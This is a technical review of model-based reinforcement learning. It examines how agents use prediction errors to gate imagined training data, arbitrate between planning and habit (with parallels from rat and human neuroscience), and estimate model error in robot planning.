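Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon$ is the largest model error among the admitted transitions, and $w_t$ is the proportion of rollouts still using the model at step $t$. The agent can set $w$ exactly but has little control over $\epsilon$, because it doesn't know the true errors.

The choice of $w$ mattered little on a noisy version of HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The only setting that clearly hurt performance was keeping 90% of transitions in long rollouts, while keeping 25% worked fairly well. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping a smaller fraction as the rollout goes on. With a maximum of seven steps, their formula keeps 44% of transitions at the first step and 6% at the last.

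Selecting data by rank includes the lowest-error fraction even early in training, when the model is inaccurate in every region, and excludes the rest even late in training, when the model is accurate in every region. Ranking regional averages would also be coarse, since all transitions in a region share one number, whereas Pan and colleagues score each transition separately.

Any rule that compares predictions only with each other has the same weakness. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of model disagreement for each step of the rollout. It flags a state whose disagreement is more than $\beta$ standard deviations above the mean for its step, and drops a rollout if too many of its states are flagged. Keeping separate statistics for each step avoids flagging states just because uncertainty normally grows with depth.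 But if the scores followed a bell curve and $\beta$ were 1, about 16% of states would be flagged whether the model was excellent or useless. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Imagination with Derived Memory*, by Mu, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), a network trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones scores each prediction, and the agent weights each prediction by its score divided by the sum over the batch. A batch of two equally convincing predictions therefore gets the same weights as a batch of two equally unconvincing ones.

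### Random draw or threshold?

Hafez and colleagues' random gate produces rollouts of about one step on average, both in a region where the scaled error is 0.49 and in one where it is 0.51. If they had instead used a fixed threshold, admitting every transition with a scaled error below 0.5 and capping rollouts at seven steps, the first region would produce seven-step rollouts and the second would produce none.

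The difference matters because the average comes from only 40 predictions. If the true scaled error is 0.45 and chance raises the estimate to 0.55, the threshold rejects all imagined data from the region, whereas the random gate lowers the probability of admission from 55% to 45%. The threshold is also more likely to switch regions on and off as the estimate fluctuates, which would fill the buffer with bursts of data from one region and then another.

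However, a random draw doesn't select the better predictions within a region. At a scaled error of 0.8, the gate rejects four in five transitions, and those it admits are on average as wrong as those it rejects. In the bound above, random admission lowers $w_t$ but leaves $\epsilon$ about the same, since the gate still admits some transitions from every region with a scaled error below 1. A threshold can lower both if it is applied to a signal that reflects the size of the error. A threshold on a ratio like the one in step 3 could admit the region at 0.5 and reject the one at 0.02.

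For a single update, using an imagined transition with probability 0.2 has the same average effect as always using it with a weight of 0.2, but weighting adds no randomness. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) weight every imagined transition by the model's predicted confidence. With a random draw, the model doesn't have to predict rejected transitions, and a rejection during a rollout also ends the rollout, which saves computing the later steps.

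An agent that refuses one transition doesn't have to end the rollout. It could leave out that transition and continue from the predicted state. With a scaled error of 0.5 and a cap of seven, it would then keep 3.5 transitions per rollout on average instead of 1.0. Pan and colleagues compared the two versions on their noisy running task. Continuing gave better results, which they attribute mainly to a greater variety of imagined transitions, but stopping ran faster. Their result comes from one task and a different signal. It is also surprising, because every step after a refused one starts from a state that the agent has just judged doubtful. An actor trained on many slightly implausible states may cope better than one trained on a few plausible ones.

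### The grasping experiment

The 2019 experiment used a simulation of NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot developed at the University of Hamburg. The robot received 64 × 32 pixel images of the table and controlled two joints. Hafez and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds. A successful grasp earned 10 points.

| Agent | Average reward over training | Final reward |
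|---|---|---|
| No imagination | −2.039 | 5.4 |
| Imagination without a gate | −0.548 | 8.3 |
| Imagination with the gate | 5.571 | 9.4 |

The gate improves the average reward over training more than the final reward. Adding ungated imagination raises the final reward by 2.9 points, and adding the gate raises it by another 1.1. For the average over training, ungated imagination adds about 1.5 points and the gate about 6.1. The ungated agent therefore ended up nearly as good as the gated one, but did badly for much of its training. For a physical robot, the average may matter more, since every failed attempt takes time and may cause damage.

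The gate may have helped by keeping out bad data while the model was still poor. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because the gate did at least two things at once. It favoured some regions over others according to their errors, and it shortened rollouts from the full depth to an average of between zero and five steps. Shorter rollouts might have helped even if they had been ended at random.

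In *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta and Lee (2026) add a gate to DreamerV3, an agent that learns its policy from imagined rollouts. The gate uses an estimate of how far a rollout has strayed from familiar states. A hard version stops adding predicted rewards at some step and uses the estimated value of the state reached there, while a soft version shifts gradually from predicted rewards to estimated values. Gupta and Lee treat finding the source of any improvement as a central problem in evaluating such gates, because a gain over the original agent could come from the distance estimate, a generally better horizon, the extra networks they train, or a change in the size of the updates. They therefore compare the gated agents with agents that use fixed cut-offs and with an agent that trains the extra networks but never cuts a rollout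 short. They report that the gated agents learned faster and did better late in training than either alternative.

A similar check would be easy to run for the grasping robot. One could record how often the gate admits a transition at each depth, then train a second agent that admits the same share at random, regardless of region. If the second agent did as well as the first, the average prediction error would have contributed nothing beyond a suitable rollout length. Swapping the scaled errors between regions would be a stricter test, because the gate would admit transitions as often as before but in the wrong regions.

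Hafez and colleagues tested maximum rollout depths of 1, 2, 7 and more, and the larger caps did not cause the damage usually associated with long rollouts. In *Dreamer-SAC*, a simulated driving system without such a gate, moderately long rollouts made learning more efficient, but very long ones gave poorer results, which *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) attributes to biased value estimates. At least part of this difference arises because the gate already keeps rollouts short. At a scaled error of 0.3, for example, removing a cap of seven lengthens the average rollout only from 2.1 to 2.3 steps. Raising the cap therefore changes a gated agent's rollouts much less than it appears to, so the depth test gives only weak evidence that deep rollouts are safe.

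Pan and colleagues tested gating and depth more broadly, though with model disagreement as the signal. They compared their gated agent with MBPO, a similar agent without a gate, on four simulated robots at maximum depths of 1, 4, 7 and 10. The two performed about equally well at a depth of 1. At greater depths, the ungated agent got rapidly worse, while the gated agent performed as well as before and sometimes better. When they added noise to the robot's actions, depth still made little difference to the gated agent on the running task, but longer rollouts hurt its performance on Walker2d, a walking task. Their agent also subtracts a small penalty for uncertainty from each imagined reward, so the gate may not be the only reason it did better. Still, the similar results at a depth of 1 suggest that a gate helps mainly by making long rollouts usable, and that an agent with very short rollouts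 needs it less.

The grasping experiment covers only one simulated task with two joints. It doesn't include an agent that uses ensemble disagreement, the most common alternative, to decide when to use imagined data, so it can't show whether average prediction error is a better or worse signal than the alternatives. It also uses only five seeds, which is few for a method whose results depend on chance successes early in training.

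### Later uses of the gate

Hafez and colleagues made the clearest later use of their own gate in 2020, when they tested it again on the grasping task as one of three variants, each with five seeds. They tried a sparse reward, given only for grasping or toppling the glass, and a dense one that also penalised distance from it. The base algorithm, DDPG, is a standard method for continuous actions and made no visible progress alone. With gated imagination it learned under both reward schemes, though more slowly than the group's newer variants. The comparison did not include ungated imagination, so the results support imagination and the gate only in combination. The paper's trials on the physical robot did not use the 2019 gate.

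*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) also decides locally how far to trust the model, but it adapts rollouts to the model's own uncertainty at each point instead of its recent errors. It reports faster learning than other leading model-based methods on a standard set of simulated robots. In the earlier *Uncertainty-driven Imagination for Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kalweit and Boedecker (2017) had their agent use imagined data only when it was uncertain about its action values, where extra data would help most. The agent learned at least 40% faster than DDPG on three simulated robot tasks. Hafez and colleagues object that this rule ignores the model's errors. The objection is fair, because an agent tends to be uncertain about action values in unfamiliar places, where the model is also likely to be poor. But their own gate ignores whether the agent needs the data, so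 it can admit large amounts of accurate data about movements the robot has already mastered. The two conditions could be combined, so that the agent uses imagined data only in states where its action values are uncertain and the model's recent errors are small.

In newer variants of the gate, Hafez and colleagues drop the random draw and continue a rollout as long as learning progress, the fall in a region's average error over a time window, is not negative. A region with a perfectly steady error passes this test, though it was excluded under the 2019 gate.

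## Can the error signal also decide whether the agent plans or acts from habit?

The imagination gate controls what an agent trains on, but an agent can also use its prediction errors to choose how to act. At each real step, an agent with a learned model and a learned policy can either plan, by trying out actions in the model, or follow the policy directly, which is faster and resembles a habit. Researchers call this choice arbitration. A mistake in arbitration usually does less damage than a mistake in gating, because a bad plan leads to one poor real action and the agent records what actually happened, whereas a wrong imagined transition goes straight into the training data.

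### Learning progress

Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Curious Meta-Controller*, base the choice on whether the average prediction error is rising or falling. They define learning progress as the earlier average minus the present one:

$$LP_t = \bar e_{t-W} - \bar e_t$$

Progress is positive when the error has fallen. Each average covers 40 predictions, and $W$ is 20, so the two windows share 20 predictions. The shared errors cancel, which leaves

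$$LP_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{mean of errors 41 to 60 predictions back} - \text{mean of the newest 20 errors}\right)$$

The sign of the progress therefore depends only on which of two batches of 20 predictions was worse.

### The two meta-controllers

The Curious Meta-Controller keeps one average for the whole model. If progress at the previous step was zero or more, the agent plans. The policy proposes three actions, the model predicts their rewards, and the agent adjusts the actions in ten small steps to reduce

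$$\left(R^* - \sum \hat r\right)^2$$

where $R^*$ is a target return, usually 1. The agent executes the first action and then checks its progress again. If progress is negative, it takes the policy's action instead. In both cases it adds random noise to explore.

Planning changes the action only if the model predicts that the next three movements affect the reward. When the hand is far from the glass and the only rewards are for grasping or toppling it, the model may predict zero reward whatever the hand does. Planning then leaves the policy's proposal unchanged.

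The agent also receives a curiosity bonus equal to $-LP_t$. If the average error rises from 0.3 to 0.5, progress is −0.2 and the bonus is +0.2. This rewards the policy for actions that expose the model's errors, and the model then trains on the results. When the average falls back to 0.3, the agent receives a penalty of 0.2, so it can't keep collecting the bonus from errors that just go up and down. The 2019 controller also shrinks the bonus over time.

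In tests of the Curious Meta-Controller on grasping, planning three steps ahead worked much better than planning one, but four or five steps worked slightly worse than three. Hafez and colleagues suspected that the longer rollouts were leaving the part of the state space that the learning progress measure covered. Their 2020 Intrinsically Motivated Meta-Controller therefore measures progress separately in each region. It plans if progress in the current region is zero or more, and ends the rollout when it reaches a region with negative progress, or after six steps. Suppose progress is +0.05 where the hand is, +0.01 in the next region and −0.02 in the one after that. The rollout then ends after two steps, so the agent optimises a two-step plan. A combined version also stores these rollouts as imagined training data.

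### Progress is not accuracy

Learning progress measures how the model's local reliability is changing, although Hafez and colleagues describe it as an unbiased estimator of that reliability. A model can be improving but still poor, or slightly worse than before but still accurate. The table applies the rule to four invented regions.

| Region | Earlier average | Present average | Progress | Choice |
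|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving steadily | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | Plan |
| Very wrong, improving slightly | 2.00 | 1.90 | +0.10 | Plan |
| Wrong, no longer improving | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Plan |
| Accurate, small setback | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 | Habit |

The controller plans with a model whose average error is 1.00 but does not plan with one whose error is about 33 times smaller. An inadequate model ends up in the third row once it has learned all it can represent. According to the 2020 paper, ending rollouts when progress is negative keeps imperfect predictions out of the plan, but the second and third rows are counterexamples.

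Subtracting one average from another removes constant noise. If randomness in the environment adds 1 to the expected error in both windows, it adds nothing to the expected progress. This keeps the curiosity bonus from drawing the agent to sources of randomness, as in the noisy-TV problem. The subtraction helps arbitration less, because arbitration uses only the sign of the progress. When the true progress is zero, the sign of the measured progress is random, so the agent switches between planning and habit for no reason.

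Chance affects the choice between planning and habit even when the model is changing. If a model predicts a single number, its errors follow a bell curve around zero, and the expected squared error is 20% lower in the newer batch than in the older one, the controller plans only about 69% of the time. If the expected squared error is 20% higher, it still plans about a third of the time. Both papers use deterministic tasks, as far as their descriptions show, and the 2020 paper leaves random environments to future work, so the resistance to noise has been argued for but not shown experimentally.

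A single surprise can also affect the controller long afterwards. Suppose the model predicts no reward for a grasp that earns 1, and all its other errors stay constant. The surprise adds 1/40, or 0.025, to the average error. For the first 20 predictions, counting the surprise itself, progress is −0.025 and the agent acts from habit. For the next 20, the surprise is in both windows and cancels out. For the last 20, it is only in the older window, so progress is +0.025 even though the model has learned nothing.

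A lasting change, such as the switch to a heavier glass that raises every error from 0 to 1, produces a similar sequence. Learning progress detects the change quickly, turning negative after a single prediction, long before the average error has risen much. But after 60 predictions both batches contain only errors of 1, so progress returns to zero and the agent resumes planning with a model that may still describe the old glass.

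These faults matter less while a model keeps improving, because falling errors then coincide with rising accuracy. The average error fell steadily in both studies. In the 2020 experiment, the robot acted mostly from habit at first and planned more later, which Hafez and colleagues attribute to more reliable predictions. The rule alone doesn't explain this, since progress should be largest while the model is learning fastest. The curiosity bonus may contribute by drawing an inexperienced policy towards places where errors are rising.

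### Did arbitration help the robot?

The 2019 study tested two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and CACLA, with and without the Curious Meta-Controller. CACLA moves its policy only towards actions that turn out better than expected. In one task, a simulated arm with three joints had to reach a randomly placed cylinder, for a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. DDPG made no progress alone but reached an average reward of 0.69 with the controller. CACLA stayed below 0.5 alone and reached 0.94 with the controller. On the harder grasping task with sparse rewards, CACLA reached 0.81 with the controller, but DDPG reached only 0.22.

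In 2020, Hafez and colleagues tested the newer controller on grasping. They measured learning speed by the area under the learning curve, where 1 would mean success in every episode from the start. With sparse rewards, the area rose from 0.028 to 0.548 for DDPG and from 0.207 to 0.579 for CACLA. With dense rewards, it rose from 0.214 to 0.554 for DDPG and from 0.379 to 0.815 for CACLA.

They then copied the best policy from each DDPG variant to the physical robot and ran 25 trials per policy. They didn't retrain the policies, but they adjusted the image encoder so that real and simulated views of the same scene had similar encodings.

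| Agent | Trained with dense rewards | Trained with sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 16% | 12% |
| Value expansion, fixed depth | 48% | 12% |
| Curious Meta-Controller | 68% | 44% |
| Intrinsically Motivated Meta-Controller | 80% | 76% |
| The same, with imagination | 88% | 76% |

The physical robot did not plan in these trials. At each step, the policy network mapped an image to a motor command, so the success rates measure habits the robot had learned with the help of planning. During training, the planner mainly suggested better actions to explore.

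With 25 trials, each grasp accounts for four percentage points. Adding imagination under dense rewards raised success from 80% to 88%, a difference of two grasps that could easily be chance. The sparse-reward gap between the two meta-controllers is eight grasps, which is harder to dismiss as chance. But each figure describes one selected policy, and another training run of the same algorithm might have produced a better or worse one.

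The results are good evidence for the combined agent but weak evidence for using learning progress to decide when to plan. The 2020 agent adds a planner, a curiosity bonus and a switching rule to plain DDPG, and the experiments don't test these additions separately. Comparing it with an agent that planned equally often but at random moments would show whether the timing matters. To test whether the change in error is more useful than the error itself, it could also be compared with an agent that planned only where the average error was low.

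Both controllers also ignore the quality of the habit. Early in training, the policy may be even worse than the model, so a poor plan could still be better than acting from habit. Theories of arbitration in animals and people usually base the choice on a comparison of the two systems.

### Planning and habit in rats

In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by feeding the rats beforehand, and test whether they still press the lever when no food arrives. Rats with moderate training press less, but rats with long training press about as much as before, which suggests that they no longer use a prediction of what the lever delivers.

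Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the switch with two learning systems. One searches a tree of predicted outcomes, as a planner does. The other stores a single value for each action, as Q-learning does. Each system uses Bayesian inference to maintain a distribution over the true value of an action, and the system with the smaller variance supplies the value:

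$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{mean of } Q_{\text{tree}} & \text{if } \operatorname{Var}(Q_{\text{tree}}) < \operatorname{Var}(Q_{\text{cache}}) \\ \text{mean of } Q_{\text{cache}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The variance here measures ignorance of the true value, not noise in the payoffs.

Tree search has an early advantage because one new observation immediately affects the values of all earlier actions, whereas stored values update slowly. But each step of the search adds some computational error. In simulations, stored values eventually controlled the lever press, which was two steps from the food. Tree search continued to control the magazine entry, one step away, and both actions when the rat had to learn two actions for two different foods. Daw and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in the animal experiments, aiming for a qualitative match rather than a close numerical fit.

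The rats shifted from planning to habit, whereas the robot planned more as training went on. The robot had to learn a model of a visual scene from nothing, and its rule did not penalize planning for the time or computational error involved. Hafez and colleagues call their approach behaviourally and neurally plausible, but these opposite trends make the comparison with animals loose.

### Reliability from prediction errors

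Maintaining full distributions over values takes a lot of computation. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, proposed that the brain instead estimates each system's reliability from that system's recent prediction errors. The planner's error is a state prediction error, which is large when an action leads to a state to which the model gave a low probability. The habit system's error is a reward prediction error, the difference between the value a person expected and the value they got.

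Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, set out the calculation. The habit system's unreliability follows the size of its recent reward errors, ignoring their sign. In its simplest form, this is a running average:

$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega + \eta\left(|\delta| - \Omega\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the latest reward prediction error and $\eta$ sets how fast old errors fade. The planner's unreliability comes from a Bayesian estimate based on the history of state prediction errors. Let $R_{MF}$ and $R_{MB}$ be the resulting reliabilities of the habit system and the planner, where 1 is fully reliable. They set the rates at which control moves between the systems:

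$$\alpha = \frac{A_\alpha}{1+e^{B_\alpha R_{MF}}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{A_\beta}{1+e^{B_\beta R_{MB}}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate from habit to planning and $\beta$ the rate from planning to habit. The constants $A$ and $B$ differ from person to person. The planner's share of control, $P$, then changes according to

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \alpha(1-P) - \beta P$$

and settles at $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ if the rates stay constant. The person's final estimate of an action is the average of the two systems' values, weighted by $P$.

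For example, let both $A$ constants be 1, both $B$ constants be 4, and the planner's reliability be 0.5. If the habit system's reliability is 0.8, then $\alpha$ is 0.04, $\beta$ is 0.12, and the planner's share settles at about 25%. If the habit system's reliability falls to 0.3, $\alpha$ rises to 0.23 and the planner's share rises to 66%, even though the planner's reliability hasn't changed. Hafez and colleagues' controllers can't respond this way because they monitor only the model.

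Measuring reliability by the size of the errors again confuses noise with bias. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the model predicts these probabilities correctly. If the state prediction error is one minus the probability the model gave to the state that occurred, it is 0.5 every time. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect model's error averages 0.18. Error-based reliability is therefore lower in the more random environment, while the Bayesian variance can be small in both. When the model is inadequate, though, the errors are still the better warning, as with the straight line fitted to a curve.

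### Evidence from the brain

Lee and colleagues tested their theory with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, varied with the reliability of each system and with the comparison between the two. When the planner had more control, these regions were also more negatively coupled with areas that compute habitual values. Arbitration may therefore work by suppressing the habit system.

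Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, replicated the prefrontal signals in 22 people, though two of the original researchers also worked on this study. Participants made two choices in a row to win tokens whose value changed from trial to trial. The team varied how random the transitions were and whether the second choice had two or four options. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time.

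The original theory did not fully explain the behaviour. People planned more when they had more options, which Kim and colleagues had not expected. They relied more on habit when the transitions were random, especially if there were also many options. The best of 117 model variants included both factors. In simulations of the same task, a pure planner made better choices than a pure habit learner even when transitions were random. Some participants may therefore have stopped using a model that was still useful, because the random transitions made it look unreliable.

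The 2024 study by Kim and colleagues applied the 2014 theory to 30 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 30 healthy people. The patients relied more on habit, and in the fitted model this came from greater uncertainty in their planning system. Their prefrontal activity also followed the planning system's reliability less strongly. Patients with more severe compulsions had a weaker connection between the prefrontal cortex and the putamen, a deep brain area involved in habits (r = −0.57). These are correlations, so they can't show whether poor arbitration causes compulsions.

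*Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) found activity in an overlapping prefrontal area when people weighed advice from others against their own experience. The area may therefore compare sources of information more generally, not only planning and habit.

Researchers also dispute whether the brain has two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum had been linked to habitual reward errors, but Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that it reflected both habit-based and planning-based predictions, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, defends the habit system with a large imaging sample that showed both kinds of learning signal in the striatum. This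 supports the existence of habit computations, but it is consistent with either a shared circuit or two separate ones. Ding also found behavioural evidence that three kinds of prediction error guide arbitration, one more than in the 2014 theory.

A rival explanation is that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In an experiment by Kool, Gershman and Cushman that Hafez and colleagues describe, people planned less when planning offered little extra reward, even though they had a perfect model of the task and extra time to respond. Doubts about the model's reliability can't explain that result, because the model was perfect.

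Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, built this trade-off into an artificial agent. The agent had to steer a spaceship past several planets with a single burst of thrust. A separate controller learned by reinforcement when to stop imagining and which model to use, with a penalty for every imagined attempt. The controller learned to use fewer attempts when the penalty was larger.

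Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents that imagined a fixed number of attempts. With five planets, an agent that acted without imagining had an average loss of 0.583. The best result with a crude model was 0.375, compared with 0.117 for a better model and 0.068 for a perfect simulator. The agents that imagined also had larger networks, which may account for part of the gain, but results with the crude model tended to improve further when the agent imagined more than one attempt. Rejecting every inaccurate model would have lost that improvement.

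## Can an agent estimate the error of predictions it has never tested?

An agent can compute an average prediction error only where it has recorded outcomes, but rollouts also pass through states and actions it has never tried. An error predictor can fill part of this gap. It is a second function, trained on recorded errors, that estimates the model's error for any input. Suppose the model's mean squared error was 0.1 for pushes 10 cm from the edge of the table and 0.3 for pushes at 20 cm. The error predictor might give 0.2 for a push at 15 cm, where the robot has never pushed the glass.

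Wrong predictions can look convincing, so inspecting them often doesn't help. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) calls such predictions hallucinations and traces them to three parts of a model: the encoder, the function that predicts the next encoded state, and the decoder that turns the result back into an image. Each part can fail outside the limited range of states and actions it was trained on, and later parts amplify earlier mistakes. *MEND* (2026) adds a detector that scores each predicted state without access to the real outcome. It also locates suspicious patches of the scene, which the system can correct or save for further training.

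### Learned variance

The simplest error predictor is an extra output of the model. For each input, the network gives a prediction $m$ and a variance $v$. Once the agent observes the outcome $Y$, it computes the miss $r = Y - m$ and adjusts the network to reduce

$$\frac{r^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\log v$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$ assigns to the outcome. The first term penalises a small variance when the prediction error is large. The second term grows with the variance, so always predicting a huge variance doesn't minimise the sum.

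To find the best $v$ at one input, average the loss over the possible outcomes and set its derivative with respect to $v$ to zero:

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{2v^2} + \frac{1}{2v} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \mathbb{E}[r^2]$$

The average loss is therefore lowest when the variance $v$ equals the expected squared error at that input. If the expected squared error is 4, the average loss is 1.19 at $v=4$, 2.00 at $v=1$ and 1.51 at $v=16$. Understating the error by a factor of four raises the loss more than overstating it by the same factor.

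Learned variance is closely related to the averages in the imagination gate. If the network could output only one variance for all inputs, the best value would be the mean squared error over the whole training set, and if it could output one per region, the best values would be the mean squared errors within each region. A real network produces something in between, a smoothed local average in which the variance at each input also depends on errors at similar inputs. The network learns which inputs count as similar, so nobody has to divide the table into regions.

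Like a large average error, a large predicted variance $v$ can reflect either noise or bias. Training the mean $m$ and the variance together can make the bias last longer. The gradient with respect to $m$ is proportional to $r/v$, where $r$ is the prediction error, so the same error produces a gradient one hundredth as large when the variance is 100 as when it is 1. In a region with large early errors, the network may raise the variance instead of improving the prediction.

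It is also hard to choose which errors to train the network on. If the network trains on the replay buffer, the agent can recompute each error with the current model, which avoids the stale errors in a moving average. But the model has already trained on the outcomes in the buffer, so the recomputed errors tend to be lower than its errors on new data.

### Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction

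Jain, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train a separate error predictor on out-of-sample errors, meaning errors on data that the main model has not yet learned from. DEUP stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the model's expected error at an input minus the expected error of the best possible predictor there:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \mathcal{U}(x) - \mathcal{A}(x)$$

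For squared error, $\mathcal{A}$ is the noise and $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared bias. This definition includes model inadequacy as well as parameter uncertainty. The method trains an error predictor $e(x)$ to estimate $\mathcal{U}$, obtains a noise estimate $a(x)$, and subtracts $a(x)$ from $e(x)$. In the earlier uneven-table example, $e$ is 1 on both parts, but $a$ is 1 on the uneven part and 0 on the smooth part. The difference is therefore 0 on the uneven part and 1 on the smooth part, which is correct because only the predictions on the smooth part can improve.

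With a fixed dataset, out-of-sample errors can come from data held back from training. An agent that keeps collecting data can test its predictions on each new transition before training on it, as in test-then-train evaluation. When data were scarce, Jain and colleagues split them in half, trained on one half, recorded errors on the other, and then swapped the halves. Doing this with two different splits gave four training examples for every original data point.

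Jain and colleagues tested the value of held-out errors by predicting how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other. They used the learned-variance loss, but trained the spread on data withheld from the main prediction. The correlation between the predicted spread and the actual error was 0.47, compared with 0.32 for a spread trained on in-sample errors. The predicted spreads were still far too small. Intervals that should have contained 68% of the outcomes contained only 36%.

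Retraining the main model also changes the errors that the error predictor has to learn. Suppose a push has an error of 0.9 before the model trains on it and 0.1 afterwards. If the error predictor's only input is the push, it gets two contradictory targets for the same input, and its best prediction is 0.5. Jain and colleagues therefore add inputs that describe the training data: how densely the data cover that point, the variance that a separate estimator gives there, and whether the main model has already trained on the point. With these inputs, the error predictor can learn that errors are larger in unfamiliar places.

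These inputs made a large difference in a test on images. Jain and colleagues trained the main model to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then showed it photographs of house numbers. They measured how well each signal ranked the model's errors, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the error |
|---|---|
| Error predictor, image only | 0.352 |
| Variance estimate alone | 0.378 |
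| Ensemble disagreement | 0.381 |
| Error predictor, density and variance | 0.419 |
| The same, with the image added | 0.382 |
| Error predictor, density, variance and seen/unseen marker | 0.426 |

The error predictor did worst when its only input was the image, and adding the image to density and variance also made it worse. It worked best when it combined and rescaled other uncertainty signals. It also takes much more compute than a moving average, since training it with density and variance inputs takes about as much as training five networks.

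### Estimating the noise

The subtraction needs a separate estimate of the noise. If the environment is deterministic, the estimate is simply zero. If the agent can observe two independent outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ from the same state and action, half their squared difference has the right expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1-Y_2)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

On the uneven part of the table, each push moves the glass 1 cm left or right. The results of two pushes from the same position differ by 0 or 2 cm with equal probability, so half the squared difference is 0 or 2, and its mean is 1, which equals the variance. A simulator can restore the same state for a second push, but a physical robot can rarely put the glass back in exactly the same position.

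When the noise cannot be estimated, Jain and colleagues set it to zero and use the whole predicted error as a pessimistic upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. This is a serious problem for exploration because it brings back the noisy-TV problem. It does less harm in a gate that decides when to trust the model. Suppose the model predicts that a glass will stay still, but it always moves 1 cm one way or the other. The predicted state never occurs, so an agent may be right to reject it even though no model could make a better single prediction.

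An estimated noise level can also be too high or too low. In an experiment with artificial noise, some of the resulting uncertainty estimates were negative, which is impossible for a squared bias. Jain and colleagues recommend clipping such values at zero.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) estimates the noise without repeated outcomes. The agent measures the model's error on a transition before and after training on it. A second network learns to predict, from the state and action, the error that remains after training. The exploration reward is the error before training minus this prediction. In a small grid world with both predictable and random transitions, this reward produced more accurate models than rewarding raw prediction error or visits to rare states.

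However, Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that with a limited model, the second network also learns the error from model inadequacy. If it learned the permanent error of the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$, subtracting that error would leave about zero. A result near zero is useful for exploration, since more data would not improve the line. But a gate that used the same difference would accept predictions that are permanently wrong.

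### The CartPole experiment

Jain and colleagues tested DEUP in reinforcement learning on CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The agent used a neural network to estimate action values, and the error predictor estimated the squared error of the value updates. The agent added a multiple of this estimate to each action's value, which made it more likely to try actions with uncertain values. In five runs, it reached low regret (the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour) sooner than agents using random exploration or two other uncertainty methods.

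The result provides little evidence about gating imagined data, because the agent had no learned model of the environment and used predicted errors to seek out uncertain actions rather than avoid them. The error predictor's only input was an estimate of how common the current state was in the replay buffer, refitted every 10,000 steps. Two equally rare states therefore received the same bonus for the same action, even if one was much harder to predict. Jain and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and leave more complex environments to future work.

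### Predicting model error in robot planning

Robot planning offers a more direct test. LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, train model deviation estimators, which predict the distance between the state a model predicts and the state the robot will actually reach. The planner may use a model for a given state and action only if

$$\hat d(s,a) < d_{\max}$$

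The states and actions that pass this test make up the model's precondition. The limit on deviation depends on the task. It was 8 cm for dropping a rod into an open box and 5 cm for dropping it into a partly closed drawer. Because the estimator predicts a distance instead of a yes or no, it can be used for tasks with different limits.

The robot arm could pick up a steel rod, lift and drop it, or open the drawer. It had a physics simulator and two simpler, hand-written models, one that assumed a held rod stays fixed in the gripper and one that described only the drawer. For each recorded movement, LaGrassa and Kroemer ran every model and measured how far its prediction was from the real result, so each real trial provided training data for all three estimators. They collected only 26 real trajectories for the box and 17 for the drawer, and enlarged the dataset by swapping the two rods and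 adding random noise.

An underestimate can make the robot drop a rod, while an overestimate only makes it pass up a usable action. The training loss therefore gives underestimates three times the weight:

$$3\max(0,\,d-\hat d)^2 + \max(0,\,\hat d-d)^2$$

If the deviation is equally likely to be 0 or 4 cm, the best estimate is 2 cm under ordinary squared error and 3 cm under this loss.

For each action, the planner uses the fastest model that passes the test. If no model passes, the planner discards the action. LaGrassa and Kroemer measured planning time from ten starting positions per task.

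| Planner | Rod in box | Rod in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 31.23 s | 103.34 s |
| Estimators, simple search | 8.98 s | 5.27 s |
| Estimators, search that favours fast models | 0.40 s | 3.69 s |
| Fixed-grip model only | 0.19 s | No plan |

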